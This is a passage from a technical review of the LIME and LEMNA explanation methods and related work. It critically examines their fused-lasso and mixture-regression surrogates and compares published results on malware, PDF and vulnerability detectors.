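   ẑᵢₖ = πₖ N(yᵢ | βₖxᵢ, σₖ²) / Σₗ πₗ N(yᵢ | βₗxᵢ, σₗ²)

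3. In the maximisation step, it sets each share to the fraction of perturbations assigned to that component, updates σₖ from their errors, and refits βₖ to them under the fused limit.
4. It repeats the two steps until the components hardly change.

Suppose two components have equal shares and an error size of 0.1, and the network's output for a perturbation is 0.9. If the first component predicts 0.8 and the second 0.5, the perturbation has a 99.9 per cent probability of belonging to the first. The assignment therefore depends on the network's output as well as the perturbed bytes.

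Finally, LEMNA picks the component that best approximates the network near the original input, ranks the features by that component's weights, and shows the top few.

The loop may give a different answer from a different starting guess, because the likelihood of a mixture can have several local optima. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, ran their own implementation of LEMNA twice on the same PDF file. Some of the most relevant features in the first run had very little relevance in the second, and vice versa. The random perturbations can also differ between runs, so the starting guess may not be the only cause.

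For both tasks, Guo and colleagues used 500 perturbations and six components. They set S to 0.0001 for code and to 10,000 for PDF files, whose features they considered relatively independent. Setting S to 10,000 effectively removes the fused limit. One explanation took about ten seconds.

### How closely the surrogate matches the network

Guo and colleagues first compared the network's output with the surrogate's output for each test input. The table gives the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the two.

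| Method | Code, O0 | Code, O1 | Code, O2 | Code, O3 | PDF files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.178 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.175 | 0.118 |
| LEMNA | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.026 |

LIME's error is 8 to 17 times LEMNA's on code and about 4.5 times LEMNA's on PDF files. Guo and colleagues conclude that LEMNA's mixture of linear regressions approximates the decision boundary much better than a single linear regression.

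The measurement doesn't support that conclusion, because it compares the surrogate with the network only once per explanation, at the input being explained. A surrogate with an intercept equal to the network's output and a weight of zero for every byte would have no error there, without explaining anything. Similarly, in Hall's simulated example, a surrogate nearly matched the model's prediction but gave a noise feature the largest attribution. To test whether the weights describe the neighbourhood, an analyst would have to compare the surrogate's outputs with the network's on perturbations that weren't used in the fit.

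Choosing among six components may also reduce LEMNA's error. If its output comes from whichever component fits the input best, LEMNA uses the closest of six approximations to the network's known output, while LIME produces only one.

Guo and colleagues count K × (2 + M) parameters in a mixture with K components and M features. For the PDF classifier this gives 822 parameters, more than the 500 perturbations used to fit them. If the perturbations divide evenly, each component has about 83 from which to estimate up to 135 weights. Fewer weights matter in practice, because features that are zero in the original file stay zero in every perturbation, but a component could still fit its own perturbations closely and fit new ones poorly.

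### Three tests of the selected features

Three further tests examine the features that LEMNA selects, so they are more informative about the explanation itself.

- In the deduction test, the researchers removed the selected features from the input. If these features caused the prediction, the network should usually change its answer.
- In the augmentation test, they copied the values of the selected features into a random input of the other class, which the network should now tend to assign to the original class.
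- In the synthetic test, they kept the selected features and filled in all the others at random, and the network should still give the original answer.

On code, removing the five highest-ranked bytes changed at least 75 per cent of the predictions, and removing 35 changed almost all of them. For PDF files, copying five features into a file of the other class changed the prediction in 75 per cent of cases. In the synthetic test, five features were enough to keep the original prediction in 85 to 90 per cent of cases. LEMNA did better than LIME and random selection in all three tests. LIME did no better than random selection on the PDF files. Guo and colleagues attribute this to sparse features that make the decision boundary less smooth.

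These are good results. The synthetic test is especially favourable to LEMNA, because the selected bytes have to produce the answer without the rest of the sequence. However, the comparison lacks an obvious baseline that selects the bytes closest to the predicted function start without querying the network. At O0, 95 per cent of functions begin with the same three bytes, 55 89 e5. A rule that chose the first few bytes of the function would remove this pattern in the deduction test and transfer it in the augmentation test. Smooth weights tend to select runs of adjacent bytes, so part of LEMNA's advantage may come simply from the useful bytes being next to each other.

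All three tests produce off-distribution inputs, as do the deletion curves for text. The synthetic test surrounds a few real bytes with random ones, and the deduction test removes bytes much as LEMNA's own perturbations do.

Guo and colleagues changed LEMNA's settings one at a time on the O0 network, with 25 selected bytes. The last three columns give the share of test inputs that the network assigned to the original class, so lower is better for the deduction test and higher is better for the other two.

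| Perturbations | Components | S | Error | Deduction | Augmentation | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0102 | 5.8% | 93.9% | 98.0% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0118 | 5.9% | 94.3% | 98.2% |
| 500 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0105 | 5.8% | 93.7% | 97.9% |
| 500 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.0114 | 5.8% | 93.2% | 97.7% |

LEMNA is clearly insensitive to changes of this size, but none of the rows tests LEMNA without the mixture or without the fused limit. A test with a single component would show what the mixture contributes, and one with a large S would show what the fused limit contributes. The PDF results offer partial evidence. LEMNA beat LIME there without an effective fused limit, so something else must explain that advantage, and the mixture is the obvious candidate.

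### What the explanations revealed, and the patches

Guo and colleagues grouped identical explanations and examined representative ones. Many matched rules that security analysts already use. At O0, LEMNA highlighted 55 89 e5, the standard function opening that saves the old frame pointer and sets a new one. At O1, it highlighted c3, the previous function's return instruction, just before the start of the new function. About 74 per cent of the functions at that level end with this instruction. Only about 30 per cent of the functions at O2 or O3 match such rules.

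Other explanations pointed to patterns that analysts would rarely write down by hand. A utility function named _start always begins with 31 ed 5e. LEMNA ranked ed and 5e as important but not 31, which also appears often in the middle of functions. This ranking makes sense to someone who knows the instruction set, but that is only limited evidence that the network relies on those bytes, since an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the network.

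The explanations also helped diagnose errors. In one case, the network missed the start of the function _start because the bytes just before it included 50 fd, part of a jump instruction that normally appears inside a function. In another, it wrongly predicted a function start after a return instruction that the compiler had placed in the middle of a function.

To correct such errors, Guo and colleagues made several copies of each misclassified input, replaced the five most misleading features in each copy with random values, and added the copies to the training data. They then retrained the network for 40 passes through the data.

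| Network | Missed before | Missed after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, O0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code, O1 | 48 | 23 | 33 | 29 |
| Code, O2 | 107 | 59 | 129 | 62 |
| Code, O3 | 83 | 15 | 41 | 39 |
| PDF files | 28 | 10 | 13 | 5 |

The code networks made these errors on test sets of four to five million bytes each, so the errors were already rare. The README of the released software, *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, gives slightly different figures for O1, with 24 missed starts and 17 false alarms after patching.

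The README describes this step as patching the network's testing errors, and the paper's error counts also come from the test set. The new training examples therefore appear to be altered copies of the inputs the researchers used to measure the improvement. Some improvement on those inputs is to be expected whichever bytes they randomise. A fairer test would count errors on programs not used in the patching and include a control network retrained on copies with randomly chosen bytes replaced. The table shows that the procedure reduces known errors, but not that LEMNA's choice of features was responsible.

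### Sampling and neighbouring weights

LEMNA creates its perturbations as LIME does, by nullifying random subsets of the features, so it can change one byte of an instruction and leave the others. For example, 55 89 e5 encodes two instructions, "push ebp" and "mov ebp, esp". If a perturbation sets the middle byte to zero, a processor would decode the last two bytes, 00 e5, as an addition of two unrelated registers. There is little reason for a compiler to begin a function that way. LEMNA thus still samples features independently and fits its regression to many off-distribution inputs.

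Zeros in the original code cause another difficulty. One explanation highlights the padding instruction 8d b4 26 00 00 00 00. If nullifying a byte means setting it to zero, no perturbation changes the last four bytes, so the network's outputs can't show how much those bytes matter. The fused limit would still tend to give them weights similar to those of their neighbours.

LEMNA's objective, unlike LIME's, has no sample weights, so it counts all 500 perturbations equally. Only the final step, choosing a component, favours a good fit near the input.

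The released example for PDF files differs from the method in the paper. According to the README, it fits a mixture model without a fused lasso to a group of real files and the network's predictions for them. It therefore has the same difficulty with correlated columns as Hall's surrogate, which also uses real rows.

The fused limit constrains only the weights. Guo and colleagues justify it by saying that the network responds to bytes that occur together, but their grouped surrogate contains sums such as x₂ + x₃, which give half the effect when only one of the two bytes is present. A rule that requires both bytes would give no effect in that case. Representing such a rule would require a product, x₂ × x₃, which LEMNA doesn't include.

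In the earlier "not good" example, the score is −1 for both words, +1 for "good" alone and 0 otherwise. If the fused limit forces the two words to have equal weights, least squares with an intercept gives each a weight of −0.5. The surrogate then outputs 0.5 with neither word, 0 with only one, and −0.5 with both. It accounts for 25 per cent of the variance in the scores, compared with 50 per cent for the unrestricted fit.

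The fused explanation is arguably more helpful, because it marks the whole phrase "not good" as negative and no longer makes "good" look irrelevant. But a model where each word separately lowers the score by 0.5 would get the same weights. The fused limit replaces the assumption that neighbouring weights are unrelated with the assumption that they are similar, and it still assumes that the words' effects add up.

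### A very tight limit and no sparsity penalty

The value S = 0.0001 is surprisingly small. The differences between adjacent weights add up to at most S, so no two of a component's 200 weights can differ by more than 0.0001. The weights of a group of bytes in the middle of the sequence can exceed those on both sides by at most 0.00005, because the rise and the fall both count toward S.

Suppose the regression's columns are masks of ones and zeros, as in LIME for text. Replacing all 200 weights with their midpoint would then change the surrogate's output by at most

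200 × 0.00005 = 0.01

for any perturbation. Each component would therefore do little more than count the remaining bytes. The network's output, meanwhile, can fall from 0.99 to 0.01 when a few particular bytes disappear. Such a surrogate could still rank the bytes in a useful order, because ranking depends only on which weights are slightly larger, but the weights would badly understate how much those bytes matter.

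Read literally, the equations use the altered input itself in the regression, with each byte as a number from 0 to 255. The bound of 0.01 then rises to about 2.55, which is much less restrictive for the sequence as a whole, but the effect of removing any single byte could still differ by at most 0.013 from its effect under equal weights. Equal weights would also have a strange meaning, because the byte ff would contribute 255 times as much as the byte 01, even though these numbers are only codes.

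*SoK* (2022), a study of explainable machine learning in computer security, applied LEMNA to a table of network traffic, with S set to 10 to switch off the fusing. One column, dTos, received a weight of 1.0, and the other listed weights were all below 0.000000001 in size. These weights are hard to compare because the columns hold raw values on very different scales. StartTime had a value of about 1.3 billion, so its weight of 0.000000000045 contributed 0.06 to the surrogate's output. dTos had a value of zero in the row being explained, so it contributed nothing. According to *SoK*, LEMNA should do better if the analyst first divides the values in such columns into ranges.

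The paper's S may also differ from the setting in the released software. The README lists the R package genlasso as a requirement, and genlasso penalises the differences between weights by a factor λ instead of imposing a fixed limit S. The λ that matches a given S depends on the data, so S = 0.0001 doesn't translate into one value of λ. The README gives no value for S or λ. It also describes the LEMNA folder once as a mixture regression with fused lasso and once as "Fused LASSO regression", so the mixture may not be part of every released example.

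A second difference from the standard fused lasso concerns sparsity. When Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the method in 2005, they used two penalties. *A simple and efficient algorithm for fused lasso signal approximator* (2010) gives them as

λ₁ Σⱼ |βⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ |βⱼ − βⱼ₋₁|

*Estimation and Selection Properties of the LAD Fused Lasso Signal Approximator* (2021) defines the fused lasso as a combination of two penalties. The first pushes individual weights to zero, as in the ordinary Lasso, and the second makes neighbouring weights alike. LEMNA's formula limits only the differences between neighbouring weights.

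A small example from lecture notes by Breheny can show why this matters. The data are nine values,

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0

and the aim is to approximate them with nine fitted values while keeping the penalties small. With λ₁ = 0, λ₂ = ½ and half the squared error as the measure of fit, the best solution is

⅙, ⅙, ⅙, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔, ⅙, ⅙, ⅙

The middle block is easy to see, but all nine values are nonzero, including six that should be zero. Raising λ₁ to ⅙ makes those six exactly zero and lowers the middle values to ½. Breheny uses the example to show that the fused lasso also needs special algorithms. A method that starts with all values at zero and changes one at a time stays there, because any single change creates two jumps, and their penalty outweighs the improvement in fit.

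In a simulation in the blog post *ADMM Generalized Lasso*, penalizing only the differences between weights also wrongly left every weight active, while the full fused lasso identified the right ones. LEMNA's explanations are still short, but only because it shows just the highest-ranked features.

Warnecke and colleagues observed the consequences in security software. For one malicious Android program, LEMNA gave 2,048 instructions a relevance above 0.2, where the maximum is 1. LRP, a method that traces the output back through the network's layers, gave 14 instructions a relevance that high. LEMNA also gave high relevance to many tokens on a recurrent network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. They attribute this to LEMNA's basic design and its use of the fused lasso. They used three components and S = 0.001 for sequences, which differs from the original paper's settings, but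 the limit was similarly tight. In their wider comparison, LEMNA scored below the best gradient-based methods.

### What several linear regressions add

Guo and colleagues use the mixture to approximate curved boundaries. In their drawing, several straight lines follow the curve, and the line that passes closest to the input provides the explanation. For this to work as a prediction, the model has to use different lines for different inputs. In LEMNA's formula, however, each component has the same share πₖ everywhere. The average output that the mixture predicts for an input x is therefore

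π₁β₁x + … + π_Kβ_K x = (π₁β₁ + … + π_Kβ_K) x

which is a single linear regression. Suppose two components have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and a byte has a weight of 0.2 in the first and −0.1 in the second. The mixture's average prediction is the same as that of one regression in which the byte has a weight of 0.11. If every component satisfies the fused limit, so does this average. As a function from inputs to average outputs, the mixture can't bend at all.

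Some mixture models avoid this restriction by letting the shares depend on the input. The paper cites one kind, the hierarchical mixtures of experts in Jordan and Jacobs's 1994 work, but LEMNA's equations leave out that dependence.

The paper also cites Marin, Mengersen and Robert for the claim that a mixture can approximate almost any decision boundary. A companion paper, *Explaining Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2018), cites the same work for a different claim, that a mixture can approximate any probability density. A density describes how often different outputs occur, and a model can match it without representing which inputs produce which outputs.

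Any advantage over a single regression must therefore come from assigning perturbations to components, which can help considerably. In Amoukou and Brunel's model, which switches between x₁ + x₂ and x₃ + x₄, LIME blended the two formulas. With enough samples and no fused lasso constraint, a mixture of two regressions could recover them separately, because each sample fits one formula exactly. The component that matched the original input would then usually give the right features, unless both formulas had similar outputs at that input.

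Assigning perturbations to components can also produce an excellent fit with a useless explanation. Suppose a network's output is 0.99 when the decisive bytes are intact and 0.01 when any of them is missing. Two regressions with intercepts of 0.99 and 0.01 and all other weights zero would together fit every perturbation perfectly. The expectation step would sort the perturbations by the network's output, and neither regression would show which bytes matter. The networks that find function starts have outputs near these two extremes, so the example is fairly close to LEMNA's main application, although the printed formula has no explicit intercept. A small fitting error after assignment is therefore poor evidence that the chosen component's weights are right.

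### The companion method for images

The companion paper combines a mixture of regressions with elastic nets instead of the fused Lasso. *Towards Interrogating Discriminative Machine Learning Models* (2017), an earlier preprint on the same idea, explains that images such as handwritten digits have many highly correlated pixels, which an ordinary mixture regression handles badly. An elastic net handles them better because it shares weight among correlated features. The method allows several elastic nets with different penalties, so one component can behave more like a Lasso and another more like ridge regression.

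Guo and colleagues fitted this model by repeatedly drawing random samples from the probable parameter values. They used it to explain both single predictions and a network's behaviour across a whole class of images. To test the explanations of single predictions, they kept only the 20 highest-ranked patches of each image, or ten for the larger ImageNet photographs, blanked out the rest, and measured how often the network still gave the correct class.

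| Images | Elastic-net mixture | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 99.95% | 94.1% |
| Clothing | 100% | 98.3% | 90.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 85.6% | 66.1% | 14.2% |

The difference from LIME is negligible for digits but large for photographs, where the network's average probability for the correct class was 69 per cent with the elastic-net mixture and 47 per cent with LIME. The reported intervals overlap, however, at 48 to 90 per cent and 31 to 69 per cent. The researchers again used LIME's procedure to perturb these images, so the gain doesn't come from more realistic inputs.

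The companion paper assumes, as LEMNA does, that one component is enough to describe the network near an input. It acknowledges that this isn't always true, and suggests combining the weights of several components when it isn't. It also warns that the elastic-net version may do poorly on recurrent networks because that version "takes features independently". This is an odd description of a method designed for highly correlated pixels, unless "independently" means without regard to the features' order in a sequence. The fused lasso accounts for order only by discouraging differences between adjacent weights.

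## LIME and LEMNA compared on four security systems

LEMNA beat LIME in every test that Guo and colleagues ran, but Warnecke and colleagues found the opposite in a study first posted in 2019 and revised in 2020. They used LIME, LEMNA and four other methods to explain four security systems, and LIME's explanations were more accurate, concise and repeatable than LEMNA's on all four. One of the systems was a recurrent network, the type Guo and colleagues designed LEMNA for.

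### The systems and the methods

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published detectors and trained them on the original datasets.

| System | What it detects | Input | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Malicious Android apps | Thousands of yes-or-no features, such as permissions | Multilayer perceptron | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | 135 yes-or-no features | Multilayer perceptron | 99.4% |
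| DAMD | Malicious Android apps | Up to 520,000 raw instructions, in order | Convolutional | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Vulnerable C and C++ code | 50 tokens of code, in order | Recurrent | 90.8% |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of its input. Mimicus+ copies the design of the PDF classifier in the LEMNA paper, so the two studies can be compared directly on PDF classification.

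LIME, LEMNA and KernelSHAP need only queries. The other three methods, simple gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), need the network's internals. Integrated gradients use

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

where x′ is a reference input, such as a vector of zeros. The averaging helps when the network is saturated at x but not elsewhere on the line. LRP starts from the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the input.

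### The measures

The main measure, descriptive accuracy, works like the deletion curves for text. The researchers remove the highest-ranked features and record the score the network still gives its original answer. To remove a feature, they set a yes-or-no feature to zero, replace an instruction in DAMD with one that does nothing, or replace a token in VulDeePecker with a vector of zeros. An area of 0.5 under the curve means about half the score remained on average over the range tested, so lower is better.

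To measure sparsity, Warnecke and colleagues scale the attributions to lie between −1 and 1 and plot the share that falls within each distance of zero. The area under this curve equals 1 minus the average absolute value of the scaled attributions, so a larger area means that fewer features stand out.

Stability is the share of the ten highest-ranked features (50 for DAMD) that two runs on the same input have in common, averaged over three runs. A method is complete if it can produce a usable explanation for every input. All six methods were rated weak on robustness to deliberate manipulation, based on earlier work rather than new tests.

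### LIME ahead of LEMNA on every system

The areas under the removal curves were as follows.

| System | LIME | LEMNA | KernelSHAP | Gradients | Integrated gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 | 0.472 | 0.446 | 0.474 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.213 |
| DAMD | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 | 0.858 | 0.499 | 0.504 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.574 | 0.625 |

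On the recurrent network, LIME did as well as integrated gradients and much better than LEMNA. This is evidence that a surrogate does not need fused weights to explain such a network. On DAMD, none of the query-only methods worked. As the researchers removed the instructions that those methods ranked highest, the network kept more than 90 per cent of its score on average.

The other measures, averaged over the four systems, also favour LIME over LEMNA.

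| Method | Sparsity | Overlap between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |

LEMNA's average time comes mostly from DAMD, where one explanation took about eleven minutes on average and about an hour for the largest app. The times for the query-only methods cover only the regression, not the queries to the network.

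The perfect overlap of the last three methods is little evidence of their quality, because they use no random sampling and so return the same answer every time, whether or not it is right.

The methods also disagreed with each other. On VulDeePecker, each ranked a different set of ten features highest. One snippet reserves space for 50 characters and then copies 100 into it with the function memmove. LIME highlighted the memmove call and marked an earlier call, wmemset, as evidence against a vulnerability, while integrated gradients highlighted wmemset as evidence for one. A programmer would prefer LIME's explanation, since memmove causes the overflow, but the network may have learned to rely on something else. Warnecke and colleagues therefore judged explanations by how much the highlighted features affected the network's score, not by how sensible the explanations looked.

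"Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security" recommends integrated gradients or LRP when the network's internals are available and LIME when they aren't. It also tests another method that needs only queries: training a copy of the network on the original's answers and applying LRP to the copy. The overlap between the copy's top ten features and LRP's top ten on the original was about 0.7 for Drebin+ and 0.55 for Mimicus+. This method assumes unlimited queries, and its explanations describe the copy rather than the original network.

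### Why LEMNA marks so many features

In one malicious app from the DAMD data, LEMNA singled out 2,048 instructions, most of them no use to an analyst, while LRP singled out 14. The problem was worse on VulDeePecker, where LEMNA's sparsity was 0.416. Its scaled attributions therefore had an average size of 0.58, compared with 0.26 for LIME and 0.16 for integrated gradients.

The fused limit can produce this result. With S = 0.001, the setting for code, no two of the 50 token weights in a component can differ by more than 0.001. Warnecke and colleagues write LEMNA's regressions without an intercept, so the weights of the tokens present must add up to the output. For an output of 1 with half the tokens present, the average weight must be about 0.04. Scaling the largest weight to 1 would then leave all the others at roughly 0.975 or above. This can't have happened in every explanation, because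 the measured average is 0.58, but LEMNA's curve rises sharply near 1, as it would if this happened in many of them.

The same data give some support to the fused lasso's assumption that neighbouring tokens matter in similar ways. In the snippet above, integrated gradients mostly gave adjacent tokens attributions of the same sign, without any penalty forcing this. But a limit of 0.001 forces distant tokens to have similar weights too.

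On Drebin+ and Mimicus+, Warnecke and colleagues set S to 10,000, which effectively switched off the fused limit. LEMNA was still less sparse than LIME, scoring 0.681 against 0.757 on Drebin+ and 0.727 against 0.752 on Mimicus+, so the limit can't explain these results. The version of LIME they tested used a Lasso penalty, which LEMNA lacks.

### Too few perturbations, and rankings that change between runs

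Every LIME and LEMNA explanation used 500 perturbations, which was far too few for DAMD. According to Wainwright's guide for the Lasso, finding 50 relevant instructions among 520,000 would take about 1,300 samples, and 500 would be enough to find only about 19. On average, two runs of LIME shared two of their top 50 instructions, and two runs of LEMNA shared fewer than one.

The number of perturbations is a less convincing explanation for the low overlap on the smaller inputs. By the same guide, finding ten relevant tokens among VulDeePecker's 50 takes about 74 samples, and finding ten relevant features among Mimicus+'s 135 takes about 97. But the overlap was only 0.446 for LIME and 0.416 for LEMNA on VulDeePecker, and 0.446 and 0.304 on Mimicus+. Two random lists of ten would overlap by 0.2 on VulDeePecker and 0.07 on Mimicus+, so both methods did better than chance, but fewer than half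 of the top ten features recurred between runs.

The guide assumes a linear output, and a network that switches abruptly between two answers leaves a large residual error, which makes every weight less certain. The measure also exaggerates the instability to some extent, because it always compares ten features, even if fewer matter. Suppose a prediction depends on three of 50 tokens and both runs find all three. Noise then picks the other seven from the remaining 47, and the expected overlap is

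( 3 + 7 × 7/47 ) / 10 ≈ 0.40

This is close to the figures for VulDeePecker. An analyst would have no problem reading only the three largest weights, but would be misled about most of the weights if they read all ten. The overlap for shorter lists could have shown whether this was the case, but Warnecke and colleagues did not report it.

### Benign inputs that stay benign

LIME and LEMNA learn from differences between outputs, so some perturbations have to change the network's prediction. Warnecke and colleagues found that an explanation could sometimes work if as few as 5 per cent of the perturbations changed it. On each system, at least 94 per cent of malicious inputs met this condition, but benign inputs often failed to. At most a third of benign apps met it on Drebin+, and fewer than 6 per cent on DAMD. (The paper gives slightly different percentages in its text and its tables.) Across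 all four systems, roughly three in ten inputs could not be explained well.

This happens because only a few features make an app look malicious. Randomly removing features from a malicious app often removes some of these, which changes the network's classification. Removing features from a benign app doesn't add anything suspicious, so the network still classifies it as benign. The regression then has the same label for almost every perturbation, so the best fit is a constant with all weights at zero. For one benign Android app, KernelSHAP returned zeros for every feature, while simple gradients highlighted the touchscreen, the launcher and permission to use the internet.

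More perturbations of the same kind would not help much, because the sampler only removes features. To change the prediction for a benign app, it would have to add features from malicious apps. Warnecke and colleagues concluded that security analysts should use perturbation methods only where they have another way to handle empty explanations.

### When the sample weights are tiny

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, give another reason for unstable explanations. They studied LIME on photographs, using a ridge penalty and the sample weight

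π = exp(−m / σ²)

where *m* is the number of patches removed. At σ = 0.25, which they give as LIME's default for images, removing a single patch reduces the weight to about 10⁻⁷. Removing half the patches of a 20-patch image reduces it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. With fair coin flips, only about one mask in 50,000 removes fewer than two.

The regression minimises the weighted error plus the penalty. If nearly every perturbation has a sample weight close to zero, the weighted error is tiny whatever the surrogate predicts, so the regression minimises the total by setting all the surrogate's coefficients close to zero. The order of the coefficients then depends on whichever perturbations removed the fewest patches. In an experiment on 100 ImageNet photographs, Tan and colleagues measured the overlap between top-20 lists by the Jaccard index, the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either.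 The index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 perturbations, which means that two runs shared about 11 of their 20 patches. LIME became more stable when they increased σ or removed the sample weights.

Tan and colleagues address this by building the weights into the sampling. GLIME-Binomial keeps each patch with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and counts every perturbation equally, whereas LIME keeps each patch with probability 1/2 and then gives most of the perturbations little weight. With unlimited samples, the two methods give the same answer. Tan and colleagues report that GLIME-Binomial was stable after 200 to 400 samples at the default width.

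That last figure needs some caution, because by the paper's formula the chance of removing a given patch at σ = 0.25 is about one in nine million. Four hundred samples of a 40-patch image would almost always be 400 copies of the original photograph. All the patches would get the same weight, and two runs could agree only because the software breaks ties the same way. The method makes more sense at σ = 1, where it removes about a quarter of the patches, and it needed fewer samples than LIME there too.

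Tiny sample weights are probably not the main cause of the instability in the security systems. Warnecke and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how close each perturbed sample is to the input. If they used this similarity directly as the weight, a sample missing half the input's features would still have a weight of 0.71. LEMNA doesn't weight its samples by closeness, and it was less stable than LIME.

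### What a removal test can show

The removal test uses off-distribution inputs, as the deletion curves for text do. Warnecke and colleagues note that the perturbations LIME and KernelSHAP use differ clearly from real data, but their own removal test alters real files in much the same way.

In Mimicus+, for example, one of the features that integrated gradients most often ranked in the top five for PDF files was pos_page_avg, the average position of the pages in the file. It is present in 100.0 per cent of both the benign and the malicious files, so it can't help tell them apart, and training gave the network almost no information about what to do without it. Setting it to zero may still change the score a great deal. The test would then count it as a well-chosen feature, which would be accurate about the model but not about the data.

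The difficulty with benign inputs also affects the test. In the DAMD dataset, 863 of the 2,123 apps are benign. If no removal could change the network's classification of a benign app, even a perfect ranking would have an area of about 0.41. The scores of 0.499 for integrated gradients and 0.504 for LRP may therefore be close to the best possible. Without a score for removing random features, it is also hard to tell whether LEMNA's 0.983 is better than chance.

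Some researchers avoid the off-distribution inputs by retraining the network without the removed features. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) uses a form of descriptive accuracy that removes features from both training and evaluation. On three intrusion datasets, LRP did better than integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. However, a retrained network can use a correlated feature in place of a missing one, so this measures how useful the features are for the task rather than how much the original network relied on them. The comparison doesn't include LIME or LEMNA.

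### The opposite ranking on PDF files

LIME did no better than random selection on PDF files in the LEMNA paper, but it clearly outperformed LEMNA on them in the later comparison. The two studies differed in several ways.

| | Guo and colleagues | Warnecke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions in the mixture (K) | 6 | 3 |
| Perturbations | 500 | 500 |
| Limit S for PDF files | 10,000 | 10,000 |
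| Limit S for code | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| LEMNA software | Their own | A re-implementation |
| Accuracy of the PDF network | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| Result of removing features | Share of inputs that keep their label | Average score for the original label |

Most of these differences are unlikely to have reversed the ranking. S was the same for PDF files. Using three regressions instead of six cuts the parameters from 822 to 411, which should make the fit more reliable with 500 perturbations. Guo and colleagues also saw little change on code when they reduced the number of regressions from six to four. Both studies set the highest-ranked features to zero, and for a network that is nearly always confident, the share of labels kept should be close to the average score.

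The remaining explanation is a difference in software. Either the re-implementation of LEMNA performs worse than the original, or the two studies ran different versions of LIME. Running both versions of each method on one trained network would settle the question. Warnecke and colleagues had less reason to favor one of the six methods, since they hadn't invented any of them, but their code could still contain a mistake.

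### Re-tests from 2025 and 2026

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) compares LEMNA with LIME and several other methods, using published implementations where they existed, including the code released with LEMNA. The comparison covers networks for three two-class tasks. The overlap is again the share of the top ten features that two runs have in common, and the time is for the whole test set.

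| Task | Features | Overlap: LIME | Overlap: LEMNA | Sparsity: LIME | Sparsity: LEMNA | Time: LIME | Time: LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 135 | 0.116 | 0.381 | 0.785 | 0.970 | 194 s | 2,297 s |
| Phishing websites | 38 | 0.559 | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.935 | 18 s | 517 s |
| Network intrusion | 39 | 0.419 | 0.740 | 0.741 | 0.893 | 40 s | 1,061 s |

LEMNA was more stable and sparser than LIME on all three, which again reverses the earlier ranking, but it was 12 to 28 times slower.

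LIME's overlap of 0.116 on PDF files is barely above the 0.07 expected from random lists. This fits Guo and colleagues' claim that LIME did no better than random selection on such files, and is far below the 0.446 that Warnecke and colleagues measured with their own version of LIME. Their version only switches features off, while the released LIME code for tables redraws every column, including those for features the file doesn't have. If Guo and colleagues also used the released code, the disagreement over PDF files may be due more to the different LIME implementations than to LEMNA.

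The new results also have limits. Shreekumar and colleagues report fidelity only as curves. They say that LEMNA's fidelity was generally lower than that of their new method, XSEC, but they name LIME and not LEMNA among the methods that XSEC consistently beat. The example released with LEMNA for PDF files leaves out the fused lasso and uses real files instead of perturbations, so the LEMNA they tested may not be the method in the original paper. They also tested it only on tables, where the order of the features has no meaning. They left LEMNA out of their one task with a recurrent network because the task had more than two classes and they thought LEMNA couldn't handle that, although Guo and colleagues describe fitting a separate mixture for each class. The result on VulDeePecker therefore remains the best evidence on how LIME and LEMNA compare on sequences.

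Other recent work tests LIME without LEMNA. Knab and colleagues report that new variants of LIME are usually compared with earlier variants that have public code. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) ran LIME on three kinds of classifier and four datasets of network traffic. In six of the twelve combinations, standard LIME returned the same top features in every run. When the researchers made the perturbations follow the rules of network protocols, the average overlap between runs in those six fell to 0.575. They changed the sampling and the repair of invalid records together, so the effect of each is unknown.

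Faithfulness was measured by correlating the attributions with the effect of replacing features by their average values. This correlation also changed sign in five of the twelve combinations, including all four with a deep network. For those networks, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07, while SHAP's only fell from 0.63 to 0.62. LIME's perfect repeatability in the standard runs thus depended on the choice of perturbations, and an analyst who relied on it would not have known that more realistic perturbations could give a different explanation.

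## Lasso attribution of language-model answers to passages in the prompt

The four security systems each return a score, which a surrogate can approximate directly. A language model instead returns text, often an answer based on documents that the user or a search tool has put in the prompt. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, use the term "context attribution" for the task of finding which parts of those documents led to the answer. Their method, ContextCite, follows LIME's procedure, with sentences as features and a Lasso regression as the surrogate.

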